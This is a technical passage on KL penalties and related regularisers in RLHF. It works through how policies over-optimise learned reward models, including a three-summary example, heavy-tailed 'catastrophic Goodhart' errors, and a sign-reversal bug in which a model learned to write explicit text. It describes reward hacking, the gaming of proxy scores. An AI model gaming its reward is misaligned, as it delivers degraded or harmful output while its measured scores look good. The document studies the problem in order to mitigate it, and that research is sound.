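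On this reading, β sets how much the policy updates on the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update, and a weak one as leading the policy to treat the evidence almost as absolute truth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1 predicts that labellers will choose a over b 73% of the time, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's odds of producing a rather than b by 2.7. At β = 0.05, the value in the main 2020 runs, it multiplies them by 2.7 twenty times over, or by about 485 million. That would be the right update after 20 independent pieces of evidence of this strength, but the reward model's score is only one piece.

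As β approaches zero, the highest score outweighs any difference in starting probability, and the optimal policy π* produces only the top-scoring summary. If several summaries tie for the top score, π* divides its output among them in proportion to their starting probabilities. When β is exactly zero, any mixture of the tied summaries is equally good. As β grows large, π* approaches the starting model.

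Korbak, Perez and Buckley regard this collapse onto the top score as a flaw in the unpenalised objective, even with a perfect reward. They argue that RLHF works because it brings the policy close to a sensible target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without the KL term degenerates, whereas some methods that match a target distribution without maximising reward work well. This is a good argument about fluency and variety, but it does little to address over-optimisation. If the reward model's scores are wrong, the target distribution is wrong too, and a policy that matches it more closely will write worse summaries.

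They also list a pattern that their account does not yet explain. During RLHF training at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that the average proxy score rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* explains part of this. Suppose the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Multiplying that distribution by e^(r/β) raises its mean by s²/β and leaves its spread unchanged, at a cost of s²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives

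gain in proxy score = s × √(2 × KL)

The explanation is only partial because PPO usually stops short of π*.

### Three summaries

Suppose the starting model can write three summaries of a post. An ordinary one has a probability of about 0.8 and a reward model score of 0, and a good one has a probability of 0.2 and a score of 2. The third is degenerate and has a probability of 10⁻⁸, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 8. The table gives the best policy at several values of β.

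| β | Ordinary | Good | Degenerate | Average proxy score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% | 0.001% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 92.5% | 0.75% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 84% | 14% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.02% | 4% | 96% | 7.8 | 17.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001% | 0.08% | 99.9% | 8.0 | 18.4 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 improves the output, because the good summary replaces the ordinary one. Lowering it further, to 0.25, ruins the output, even though the proxy score rises throughout.

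The degenerate summary overtakes the good one when their weights are equal:

10⁻⁸ × e^(8/β) = 0.2 × e^(2/β)

e^(6/β) = 2 × 10⁷

β = 6 / ln(2 × 10⁷) ≈ 0.36

In general, the crossover is the gap in scores divided by the logarithm of the ratio of starting probabilities. Because of the logarithm, a low starting probability protects less than one might expect. If the degenerate summary were a thousand times rarer, the crossover would fall only to 0.25. If the reward model scored it 11 instead of 8, the crossover would rise to 0.54.

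The last row's KL divergence of 18.4 nats is almost the same as that of the final 1.3B policy in 2020, which wrote good summaries. That policy's divergence could have come from dozens of small changes in wording, whereas the last row's comes entirely from a single bad text.

At β = 0.05, a score gap of 6 would outweigh a starting probability ratio of about 10⁵². The formula therefore suggests that the penalty in the main 2020 runs could not, by itself, have ruled out a badly overrated text. But π* describes where training would end if it could find every possible text, and a million draws from this starting model would have only a 1% chance of including the degenerate summary. The weak penalty may have been enough because training was short and no easy path led to such text.

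### An entropy bonus and a likelihood reward

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the penalty term in the reward splits in two:

−β log( π(y) / π_SFT(y) ) = −β log π(y) + β log π_SFT(y)

The first part, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. The second part rewards text to which the starting model assigns high probability.

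With the entropy bonus alone, the same derivation gives a best policy proportional to e^(r/β). π_SFT no longer appears, so every string has the same prior probability. In the example, the degenerate summary's share of the probability at β = 1 would be 99.7% instead of 0.001%.

Real text makes the problem worse, because nearly all strings are gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10²²⁶ strings of 48 tokens. If a readable summary had 20 sensible choices at each position, about 10⁶² of those strings would be readable. For the policy to write readable text even half the time at β = 0.05, the reward model would have to score every readable string about 19 points above the gibberish. Training a reward model only on comparisons between fluent summaries does not teach it such a gap. An entropy bonus therefore keeps the output varied but cannot keep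 it readable. Researchers have also tested this by experiment.

With the likelihood reward alone, the policy would lose all variety, because it would always write the summary with the highest value of r + β log π_SFT. In the example, that is the ordinary summary when β is above about 1.44, the good one when β is between 0.36 and 1.44, and the degenerate one when β is below 0.36. The degenerate summary overtakes the good one at the same β as with the full penalty.

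Ziegler and colleagues explicitly relied on the likelihood part of the penalty when they trained a model to continue passages from books in a given style. They asked labellers to judge only the style of each continuation and used the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. For those tasks, the penalty helped define good output as well as guarding against over-optimisation.

### The origin in KL control

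*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same two logarithms in a method for improving a network that writes melodies. The network had learned from real music to predict the next note, but its tunes wandered and repeated themselves. Rules from music theory could supply a reward, but they describe only part of what makes a tune pleasant, so training on them alone would overwrite what the network had learned from data.

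Jaques and colleagues took their solution from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while paying for divergence from a prior policy. They froze a copy of the trained network to serve as the prior and maximised

reward / c − KL(policy ‖ prior)

The constant c corresponds to β. In a simpler version, they added only the log-probability under the frozen copy to the reward. They noted that the best policy then always picks the same next note, and that the entropy term in the full divergence prevents this. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's. They also applied the method to strings that describe drug-like molecules.

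Ziegler and colleagues cited this work and applied the penalty to language models trained on human preferences. They used PPO in place of its learning algorithm, a form of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next token. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) returned to Q-learning in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* because they consider PPO's treatment of the KL term ad hoc. On summarisation and dialogue, their method did about as well as PPO at maximising the penalised reward, but a language model acting as judge preferred their method's outputs more often. Policies with similar penalised rewards can therefore differ in quality, at least by that judge's assessment.

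### Choosing β during training

In the simplest arrangement, β stays fixed and the drift depends on how training goes. The alternative is to fix the drift and let β vary. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used for some experiments compares the current divergence with a target at each step t:

error = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_(t+1) = β_t × (1 + 0.1 × error)

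If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 8.8, the error is 0.1, and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. This is the largest possible increase, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. A single noisy measurement therefore has little effect on β, which changes substantially only if the policy stays off target for many updates.

In theory the two arrangements lead to the same set of policies, because the best policy within a given limit on KL divergence is π* for some value of β. In practice a controller makes runs easier to compare, but it can also make drift harder to notice. With a fixed β, developers would see the KL divergence climb if the policy drifted towards a kind of text that the reward model overrates. A controller keeps the divergence near its target, so the change shows up in β instead.

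### Estimating the penalty

Software cannot sum over every possible summary, so it estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy has just written. The plain log-ratio is the simplest estimate. GRPO uses one with less noise:

q − 1 − log q, where q = π_SFT(token) / π(token)

This has the same average as the plain log-ratio and is never negative. But, as with the plain log-ratio, differentiating it does not give the true gradient of the penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows that, for a single output, it gives the gradient of KL(π_SFT ‖ π), the divergence averaged over the starting model's outputs. (That paper calls this version "reverse", while Shah and colleagues call it "forward".) Training then heads for a different best policy:

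π(y) = β π_SFT(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three summaries at β = 1, this formula gives the degenerate summary a share of 87%. The two divergences penalise different things. KL(π_SFT ‖ π) is large when the policy abandons text that the starting model often writes, but adopting text that the starting model almost never writes adds very little to it. The degenerate summary's share falls to nearly zero only when β is above 7.5.

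This calculation treats each summary as a single choice. Software applies the estimate token by token to text from the policy, and the paper shows that the result is not the exact gradient of any divergence between whole outputs. One reason is that a loss computed separately for each token ignores how an early token affects how far later tokens drift. Still, the example suggests that GRPO's penalty may be much weaker against over-optimisation than its β implies.

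Shah and colleagues compared the options on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers and there is no learned reward model to exploit. Putting GRPO's estimate in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. Of the two stable choices, the plain log-ratio in the reward gave better models than GRPO's estimate in the loss. At β = 0.05, its advantage for one 7B model averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For an 8B model from another family, the advantage was larger on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%). Large runs often save time by training on text from older copies of the policy. In that setting, none of the four combinations gave an unbiased gradient, but the same two remained stable in cases where training without a penalty did not.

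Clipping is another common source of bias. A few summaries can have extreme log-ratios that make training unstable, so some software limits each log-ratio to between −τ and τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that a small τ reduces noise but changes the objective, and that more data cannot remove the change. They recommend setting τ to clip a specific share of the samples, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. With one summary per post and 95% confidence, their formula would clip about 26% of log-ratios for 512 posts and 6% for 10,000.

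Their rule balances errors in estimating the objective, regardless of which summaries have the extreme log-ratios. The policy has made those summaries vastly more probable, and the penalty matters most for them. In the example at β = 0.5, a policy that always writes the degenerate summary has a log-ratio of 18.4 and a penalised reward of 8 − 9.2 = −1.2, compared with 1.2 for always writing the good summary. If τ is 10, clipping reduces the degenerate policy's penalty to 5 and raises its penalised reward to 3, which is higher than the good summary's.

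### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula for π* also assumes that Z is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where Z is infinite. It treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and considers how often the starting model's outputs have very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every β, and no best policy exists.

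Their first theorem shows that a policy can then raise its average score by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1, and the policy writes outputs with errors above t a fraction 10/t of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Errors above t average 1.5t, so the average score rises by about 15 whatever t is.

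| t | Share of outputs with errors above t | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The penalty almost vanishes because the KL divergence takes only the logarithm of how much more common the extreme outputs have become, and multiplies it by their tiny share of all outputs. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

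In the last row, 99.999% of the outputs are the starting model's usual ones, so people would see almost no change. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this result, in which the proxy score grows without limit while true quality ends up no better than the starting model's. The name is misleading because the result describes optimisation that achieves nothing, not damage like the rude summaries of 2020.

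The result needs three conditions:

- The proxy scores of the starting model's outputs are heavy-tailed, with a finite average.
- True quality is light-tailed, so a small KL divergence cannot change its average much.
- The score depends only on the finished text, as it does for a summariser.

This result does not require quality and error to be independent. Kwa and colleagues need independence for the opposite, reassuring result: if both are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises true quality without limit. In the formula for π*, the weight e^((quality + error)/β) is the product of one factor for quality and one for error, so if the two are independent, quality has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward model at the same β. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. It fails in the three-summary example, where the worst text has the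 large error.

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, they examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The 7B model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also used a search algorithm to find strings with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the chat model gives it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote that string 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

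This is fair evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but it covers a limited range. Taking the best of 16,000 samples corresponds to a drift of less than 9 nats, and policies in training often go further. The search went deeper, but it could have missed high-scoring strings. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Strictly, a network with a limited input length has a finite number of possible scores, so their distribution cannot be heavy-tailed. What matters in practice is whether the scores behave as if it were heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

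Even if heavy tails are possible, training may not find the policies the theorem describes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would grow together, which could still improve quality. They are more worried about controllers that hold the KL divergence at a target. With the divergence fixed, the policy can raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary outputs get worse. Limiting the score of each output would remove the heavy tail, but limiting only the average score would not, because the policy could reach that limit with a few extreme outputs and almost no divergence.

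The KL penalty fails at β = 0.3 in the three-summary example, even though no score there exceeds 8. Heavy tails are therefore not needed to explain the over-optimisation seen in 2020.

### Chi-squared penalties

In both cases the penalty fails because a logarithm grows slowly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which uses the probability ratio itself:

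χ²(π ‖ π_SFT) = average of π(y)/π_SFT(y) − 1, with y drawn from π

A policy that always writes the degenerate summary has a KL divergence of 18.4 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. If the penalty were β × χ², the degenerate summary would overtake the good one only when β fell to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This figure is not directly comparable with the KL crossover of 0.36, because β is on a different scale in each penalty. But if the degenerate summary were a thousand times rarer, the chi-squared crossover would fall by a factor of a thousand, while the KL crossover would fall by less than a third.

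The chi-squared divergence also limits the reward model's error directly. If labellers judged the starting model's outputs, and E is the reward model's root-mean-square error on them, then

average error under the policy ≤ E × √(1 + χ²)

Tang and colleagues use a bound of this kind. It also holds for heavy-tailed errors if E is finite. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would have prevented that policy.

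Huang, Zhan and colleagues build their method on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for π* to express the score in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_SFT(y) ) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the normalising constant Z cancels, and DPO can write the loss in terms of the policy instead of a separate reward model. One variant of DPO replaces the logarithm in this loss with a function that combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. The number of comparisons this variant needs to match a given policy provably depends on how well the data cover that policy. For methods without this protection, the number generally depends on the worst-covered policy that training might choose. Adding a supervised loss to DPO, which is also common, provably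 does not give the same guarantee for language models in general.

They conclude that over-optimisation comes at least partly from the algorithm, not only from a shortage of information in the data. The guarantee supports this, but the method can meet it by staying close to the starting model. The final 1.3B policy of 2020 was a good model with a KL divergence of 18 nats from its starting model. The average of a ratio is never smaller than e raised to the average of its logarithm, so the policy's chi-squared divergence was at least about 66 million. A chi-squared penalty on whole summaries would have ruled it out unless β was extremely small, because the penalty depends on how rare a text was under the starting model, not on its quality.

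## Experiments that add, remove or vary an auxiliary term

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) compared news summarisers trained with a ROUGE reward alone, with supervised learning alone and with a mixture of the two, and had people rate all three. ROUGE is a fixed formula, so there was no learned reward model to exploit, but the comparison shows how adding a supervised term to the reward affects human ratings.

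### A supervised loss mixed with ROUGE

The network began by learning to predict human-written summaries of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Reinforcement learning then continued from the best supervised version. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the likeliest next word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE score of the two, and less probable if it had the lower. The mixed version kept the supervised loss as well:

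loss = γ × reward loss + (1 − γ) × supervised loss, with γ = 0.9984

The supervised loss may have had far more influence than its weight of 0.0016 suggests, partly because γ also compensates for the different scales of the two losses. The supervised gradient always pushes the model towards the reference summary, while the reward gradient depends on a small gap between two ROUGE scores and often changes sign, so much of it probably cancels out over many updates.

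The team drew 100 test articles at random for the ratings. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each article with the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L (the reward) | Readability | Relevance |
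|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the best ROUGE scores and the worst ratings. The mixture kept about 40% of the gain in ROUGE-L and had the highest ratings on both scales. The drop in readability from 6.76 with supervised training to 4.18 with the reward alone is very unlikely to be due to chance. The mixture's lead over supervised training is less certain, because it is only about 0.3 points on each scale and the paper gives no margins of error.

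The usual fault in the reward-only summaries was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end. A summary about the racing driver Jenson Button includes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50, compared with about 42 for the supervised model's summary and 44 for the mixed model's. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order, ignoring gaps, so a stray "In" or "And" can match without belonging to a sentence. When the team instead used ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

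The mixed model's summary of the same article is written in proper sentences, but it describes Button as somebody's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not say. In this example, the supervised loss fixed the grammar but did not make the summary factually accurate.

### Removing the KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy against a learned reward without the auxiliary term, a KL penalty. They trained a classifier to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews, then used its log-odds of "positive" as the reward for continuing passages from books. The policy continued three unrelated passages, twice each, with the same words: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average score was about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive under the classifier.

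They also tried an entropy bonus without the rest of the KL penalty, with a target entropy of 30 nats. If that target applied to a whole 24-token continuation, it equals about 3.5 equally likely choices per token. The output became more varied but was still gibberish, with an average score near +8, and all six printed samples contain "Love this ride instantly". This is consistent with splitting the penalty into an entropy part and a likelihood part, where only the likelihood part favours readable text.

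With the full penalty, training against the same classifier produced a policy that wrote sentences such as "He was a real hero to the people in town." The penalty therefore kept the policy writing English rather than gibberish, but this task depended on it unusually heavily because the reward measured only sentiment. A reward model trained on comparisons of summaries has at least some information about coherence, so a summariser trained without a penalty might take longer to collapse.

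### A fluent policy with the wrong goal

A bug in the same project shows that the penalty cannot correct a reward with the wrong sign. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Presumably the first reversal applied to the whole reward, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's correct sign. The policy then maximised negative sentiment while staying close to natural language.

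The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggest that labellers should be able to halt a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

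The penalty worked as designed here. It measures how unlikely a text was under the starting model, which was trained on novels, some of which presumably contain explicit scenes. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's continuations were explicit. A policy that wrote only those, in their original proportions, would have a KL divergence from the starting model of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is less than the 10 nats the team allowed in its main sentiment runs. A KL penalty therefore protects well against gibberish but poorly against bad text that the starting model already writes fairly often. For a summariser, such text could include fluent summaries with invented details.

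### The pretraining loss in InstructGPT

OpenAI added a second auxiliary term when it trained InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues call this version PPO-ptx. It maximises

average penalised reward + γ × average[ log π(z) ]

where z is text from the data on which the model originally learned to predict words. This γ is the weight on the pretraining term, and, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, setting it to 0 gives plain PPO.

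OpenAI added the pretraining term to preserve the model's skills. According to the InstructGPT paper, reinforcement learning had made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation test. OpenAI called this an alignment tax. Adding the pretraining term greatly reduced the losses without lowering labellers' preference for the model's answers. OpenAI also reported that the term worked better than increasing the KL coefficient.

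A larger KL coefficient β is a poor substitute for the pretraining term because training measures the divergence only on the policy's own answers to prompts in the reinforcement learning set. If few of those prompts involve translation from French, the policy can lose that skill with little effect on the measured divergence. Raising β also limits the changes that labellers like. The pretraining term acts directly on the text that the model would otherwise become worse at predicting.

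Labellers clearly preferred both PPO-ptx and plain PPO to GPT-3, so the pretraining term was not responsible for the main improvement. These results also do not show that the term limits over-optimisation, because a policy could retain its ability in French and still exploit the reward model when summarising.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues provide the main experimental challenge to the KL penalty. They varied its coefficient, β, in runs with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and scored the outputs with their gold reward model. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the value of β. Penalised runs converged at a smaller divergence, so stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment would have given an equally good policy.

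At the same KL divergence, runs with the penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without it. This agrees with the theory, in which the best policy under the penalised reward has the highest possible proxy score for its divergence. But the penalised runs' gold scores were no higher, so all the extra proxy score was error. For this reason, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments.

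Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, and say they had seen some evidence of this. Even in their runs without the penalty, PPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy slowed the drift from the starting model. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The gold score is an average over answers, so it would not show a loss of variety.

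Even if the penalty is only a form of early stopping, it is useful because it makes the exact length of training matter less. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Under the fitted reinforcement learning curve, a run twice as long as the best one would have four times the divergence and keep 61% of the peak gain. A run three times as long would leave the policy worse than the starting model. To stop at the right moment, developers need a reliable measure of quality throughout training, and human ratings are slow and expensive. In the runs with larger penalties, the divergence levelled off, so a few thousand extra steps would do little harm.

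The developer still has to choose β, and if it is too small, the policy may settle well past the point where people rate its summaries highest. But it is easier to have people rate one settled policy for each of several values of β than to stop training just when a changing policy is at its best.

### Runs that combine a penalty with early stopping

If the penalty only had the same effect as early stopping, it should not improve runs that already stop early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports results that bear on this, although it was testing a different method. Policies of three sizes were trained to follow general instructions, using reward models trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the policies' answers against reference answers. Every run was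 stopped early based on its win rate during training.

| Win rate against reference answers | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat unregularised training by 4 to 9 points, even though both used early stopping. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because the team searched for the best strength of each regulariser. This gave the penalty several attempts at a good result, while unregularised training had no strength to tune. Another part may come from the algorithm, because these runs made a single update for each batch of text, which removes PPO's limit on movement from a recent policy. The penalty may matter more when nothing else slows the policy's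 movement, in which case this result is compatible with the one from 2022.

### Gradient regularisation

The method in the table's last row has no KL penalty. It maximises

average proxy score − c × ‖gradient of the average proxy score‖²

where c sets the strength and the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters. The penalty is large when a small change to the policy would change its score a great deal, so training favours policies whose scores are stable under small changes.

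The argument for it assumes that similar outputs have similar true quality. A reward model that scores two similar outputs far apart must then be wrong about the gap. Suppose the true gap between similar outputs is never more than 1, but the reward model sometimes puts it above 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it then predicts a preference of at least 95% where the correct figure is at most 73%. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues prove that such errors increase the reward model's loss by at least 2 × (0.95 − 0.73)², or about 0.1, times the share of pairs that have them. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy score produces more such pairs than one on a broad plateau.

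In practice, the software computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients. It uses the same samples both times, so this adds little time overall. In one set of runs, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the samples took 7.4 seconds.

The proof assumes that outputs vary continuously and have a measurable distance between them, which does not describe text well. The method also does not protect against a broad plateau of wrong scores, as the paper acknowledges. A reward model that overrates length might have this fault. Its scores would rise slightly with every added word, without any sharp peak, and a policy that always wrote summaries of the maximum length could be stable. The experiments used learned rewards that probably had several kinds of error, and they don't show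 which kinds the method removed.

### Resetting the reference model

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically make the current policy its reference, in place of the starting model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summarisation task, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. Resets raised a 1B policy's win rate against the reference summaries to 78.1%, compared with 62.2% under an ordinary KL penalty and 68.5% for a 2.8B policy under the ordinary penalty. Resets also helped the 2.8B policy and a 0.5B policy from another family, but made no real difference to a 1.5B policy that already won 82.5% of the time. In earlier work from 2025, three of the same researchers obtained much of the gain from refitting their reward model by making a similar change to the penalty.

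This is hard to explain with the formula for the best policy. After the first round, that policy is proportional to π_SFT × e^(r/β). If it becomes the new reference, the best policy in the second round is proportional to

π_SFT × e^(r/β) × e^(r/β) = π_SFT × e^(2r/β)

which is the best policy for the original reference with β halved. After i rounds the result is the same as dividing β by i. Resets should therefore be no better than a weaker penalty, with the same risk of over-optimisation. But when the team varied β in ordinary training, no value matched the gold score that resets achieved.

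So the path that training takes must matter, as well as the optimum it is heading for. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the gain to the late part of each round, after the reward has stopped rising. The gradient then shrinks, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current outputs falls with it. On this account, before the policy moves on, it settles in a region where the reward model is more accurate. The measurements fit this account, but they do not establish whether the gradient and the loss fall together because one causes the other. Regularising the gradient directly has worked on other tasks, which makes the explanation more plausible.

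### Penalties that block useful change

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a KL penalty strong enough to stop a decline in accuracy that had already begun. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, until its accuracy on a separate set of competition problems peaked. They then resumed training from that checkpoint with different values of β, the strength of the KL penalty, using the checkpoint as the reference. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, accuracy fell rapidly.

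Without a penalty, accuracy on the competition problems fell immediately. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy briefly improved or held steady, then fell. With β at 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. Changing the estimator of the KL divergence made no difference.

They argue that a moderate penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so a policy can abandon most of the reference model's ways of solving problems and keep a narrow set of shortcuts with little penalty. Their measurements support this, since raising β sharply reduced the divergence averaged over the policy's outputs but had much less effect on the divergence averaged over the reference model's. They also argue that a very strong penalty suppresses all departures from the reference model, including new methods that work better.

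A summariser's KL penalty depends on how rare a text was under the starting model, not on the text's quality. If an excellent summary and a rude plea are equally rare and have the same proxy score, a penalty strong enough to rule out the plea will also rule out the summary.

The decline in the *ARMOR* experiments happened because the policy had learned habits that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones, which is closer to ordinary overfitting. It was not over-optimisation of a reward model, because a program checked the answers and was equally reliable in training and testing. The results show how a KL penalty behaves under long training, but they are little help in choosing a safe β for a summariser.

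Huang, Wu and colleagues replace the penalty with correct answers from the reference model. For each problem, they add one such answer to those the current policy has just generated, and train on all of them together. This reinforces solutions that the policy might otherwise stop producing. They also train a weighted mixture of the policy and the reference model rather than the policy alone, which permits larger updates on answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. They report that accuracy then kept improving over longer training.

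### Supervised examples as a regulariser

Good examples to add to the training data are easy to find when a program can check the answers. Summaries can't be checked this way, but human-written summaries and those that labellers preferred can serve as examples instead. A model can be trained on these alongside the reward, as Paulus and colleagues did with ROUGE as the reward. Liu and colleagues (2024) treat a supervised loss as a regulariser against over-optimisation of learned rewards.

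The supervised loss and the KL penalty have different blind spots. Suppose a policy writes nonsense for one post in ten and otherwise writes exactly as people do. The probability of each human summary falls by a tenth, so the supervised loss rises by log(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats per summary. If the starting model wrote that nonsense with probability 10⁻⁸, the KL divergence from a starting model that otherwise writes as people do is

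0.1 × log(0.1/10⁻⁸) + 0.9 × log 0.9 ≈ 1.5 nats

The KL divergence is about fifteen times as sensitive to the nonsense as the supervised loss is. The supervised loss is more sensitive to the opposite fault, in which a policy stops writing most of what people write. This helps explain why adding a supervised loss to DPO does not, in general, provide the guarantee that the chi-squared method does. It also suggests that the KL and supervised terms could work well together.

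According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both kinds of restraint can suppress valuable improvements, and neither settles what the policy should maximise.

### Correcting the reward

The alternative in that paper changes the reward and adds no explicit KL penalty. It assumes that the differences between the true scores and the reward model's scores for a prompt, summed over all possible responses, total at most a budget δ. For each set of scores within the budget, a policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for those scores. The method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

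Suppose a post has two possible summaries, with proxy scores of 2 and 1.5, and the error budget δ is 1. A policy that always writes the first could have a regret of 0.5, because the second summary's true score might be 2.5. If the policy writes the first summary 75% of the time and the second 25%, its regret is at most 0.375 whichever score is wrong, and no other split has a lower maximum. The paper shows that, for any policy, one of the worst cases puts the whole error budget on a single response. The algorithm uses this result to add a simple bonus to the scores of sampled responses.

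In the paper's benchmark, the average gold score during training peaked at 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. A more pessimistic method, which maximises the worst possible score instead of minimising the worst regret, peaked at 0.79. A developer would still have to know when to stop training to get these peak scores.

The budget δ also has to match the reward model's errors. If a degenerate summary has a proxy score of 8 and a good one has a score of 2, the method always chooses the degenerate one for any δ up to 6. With a very large δ, it spreads the probability evenly over every possible response, which for text means gibberish. The exact solution does not depend on the starting model. The practical algorithm avoids that extreme because it begins with the starting model and adjusts only responses the policy has sampled.

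### Training without a KL penalty

Developers of reasoning models have moved away from the KL penalty. DAPO leaves it out, and Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as others that dropped it, though the Kimi team kept it for stability. DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of 0.001. If that penalty were subtracted from the reward, and a correct answer earned 1 point, it would take 1,000 nats of KL divergence to cancel one correct answer. Lambert shows a training run of about a million episodes for a 7B model without the penalty (β = 0). The model's reward climbed while its KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, which he describes as healthy.

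These runs used rule-based rewards, such as checking whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. Such a rule is as reliable on strange text as on ordinary text, so the policy does not need to stay near the outputs used to train a reward model. The best reasoning may also look quite unlike what the starting model usually writes, and a penalty would slow the policy's progress towards it.

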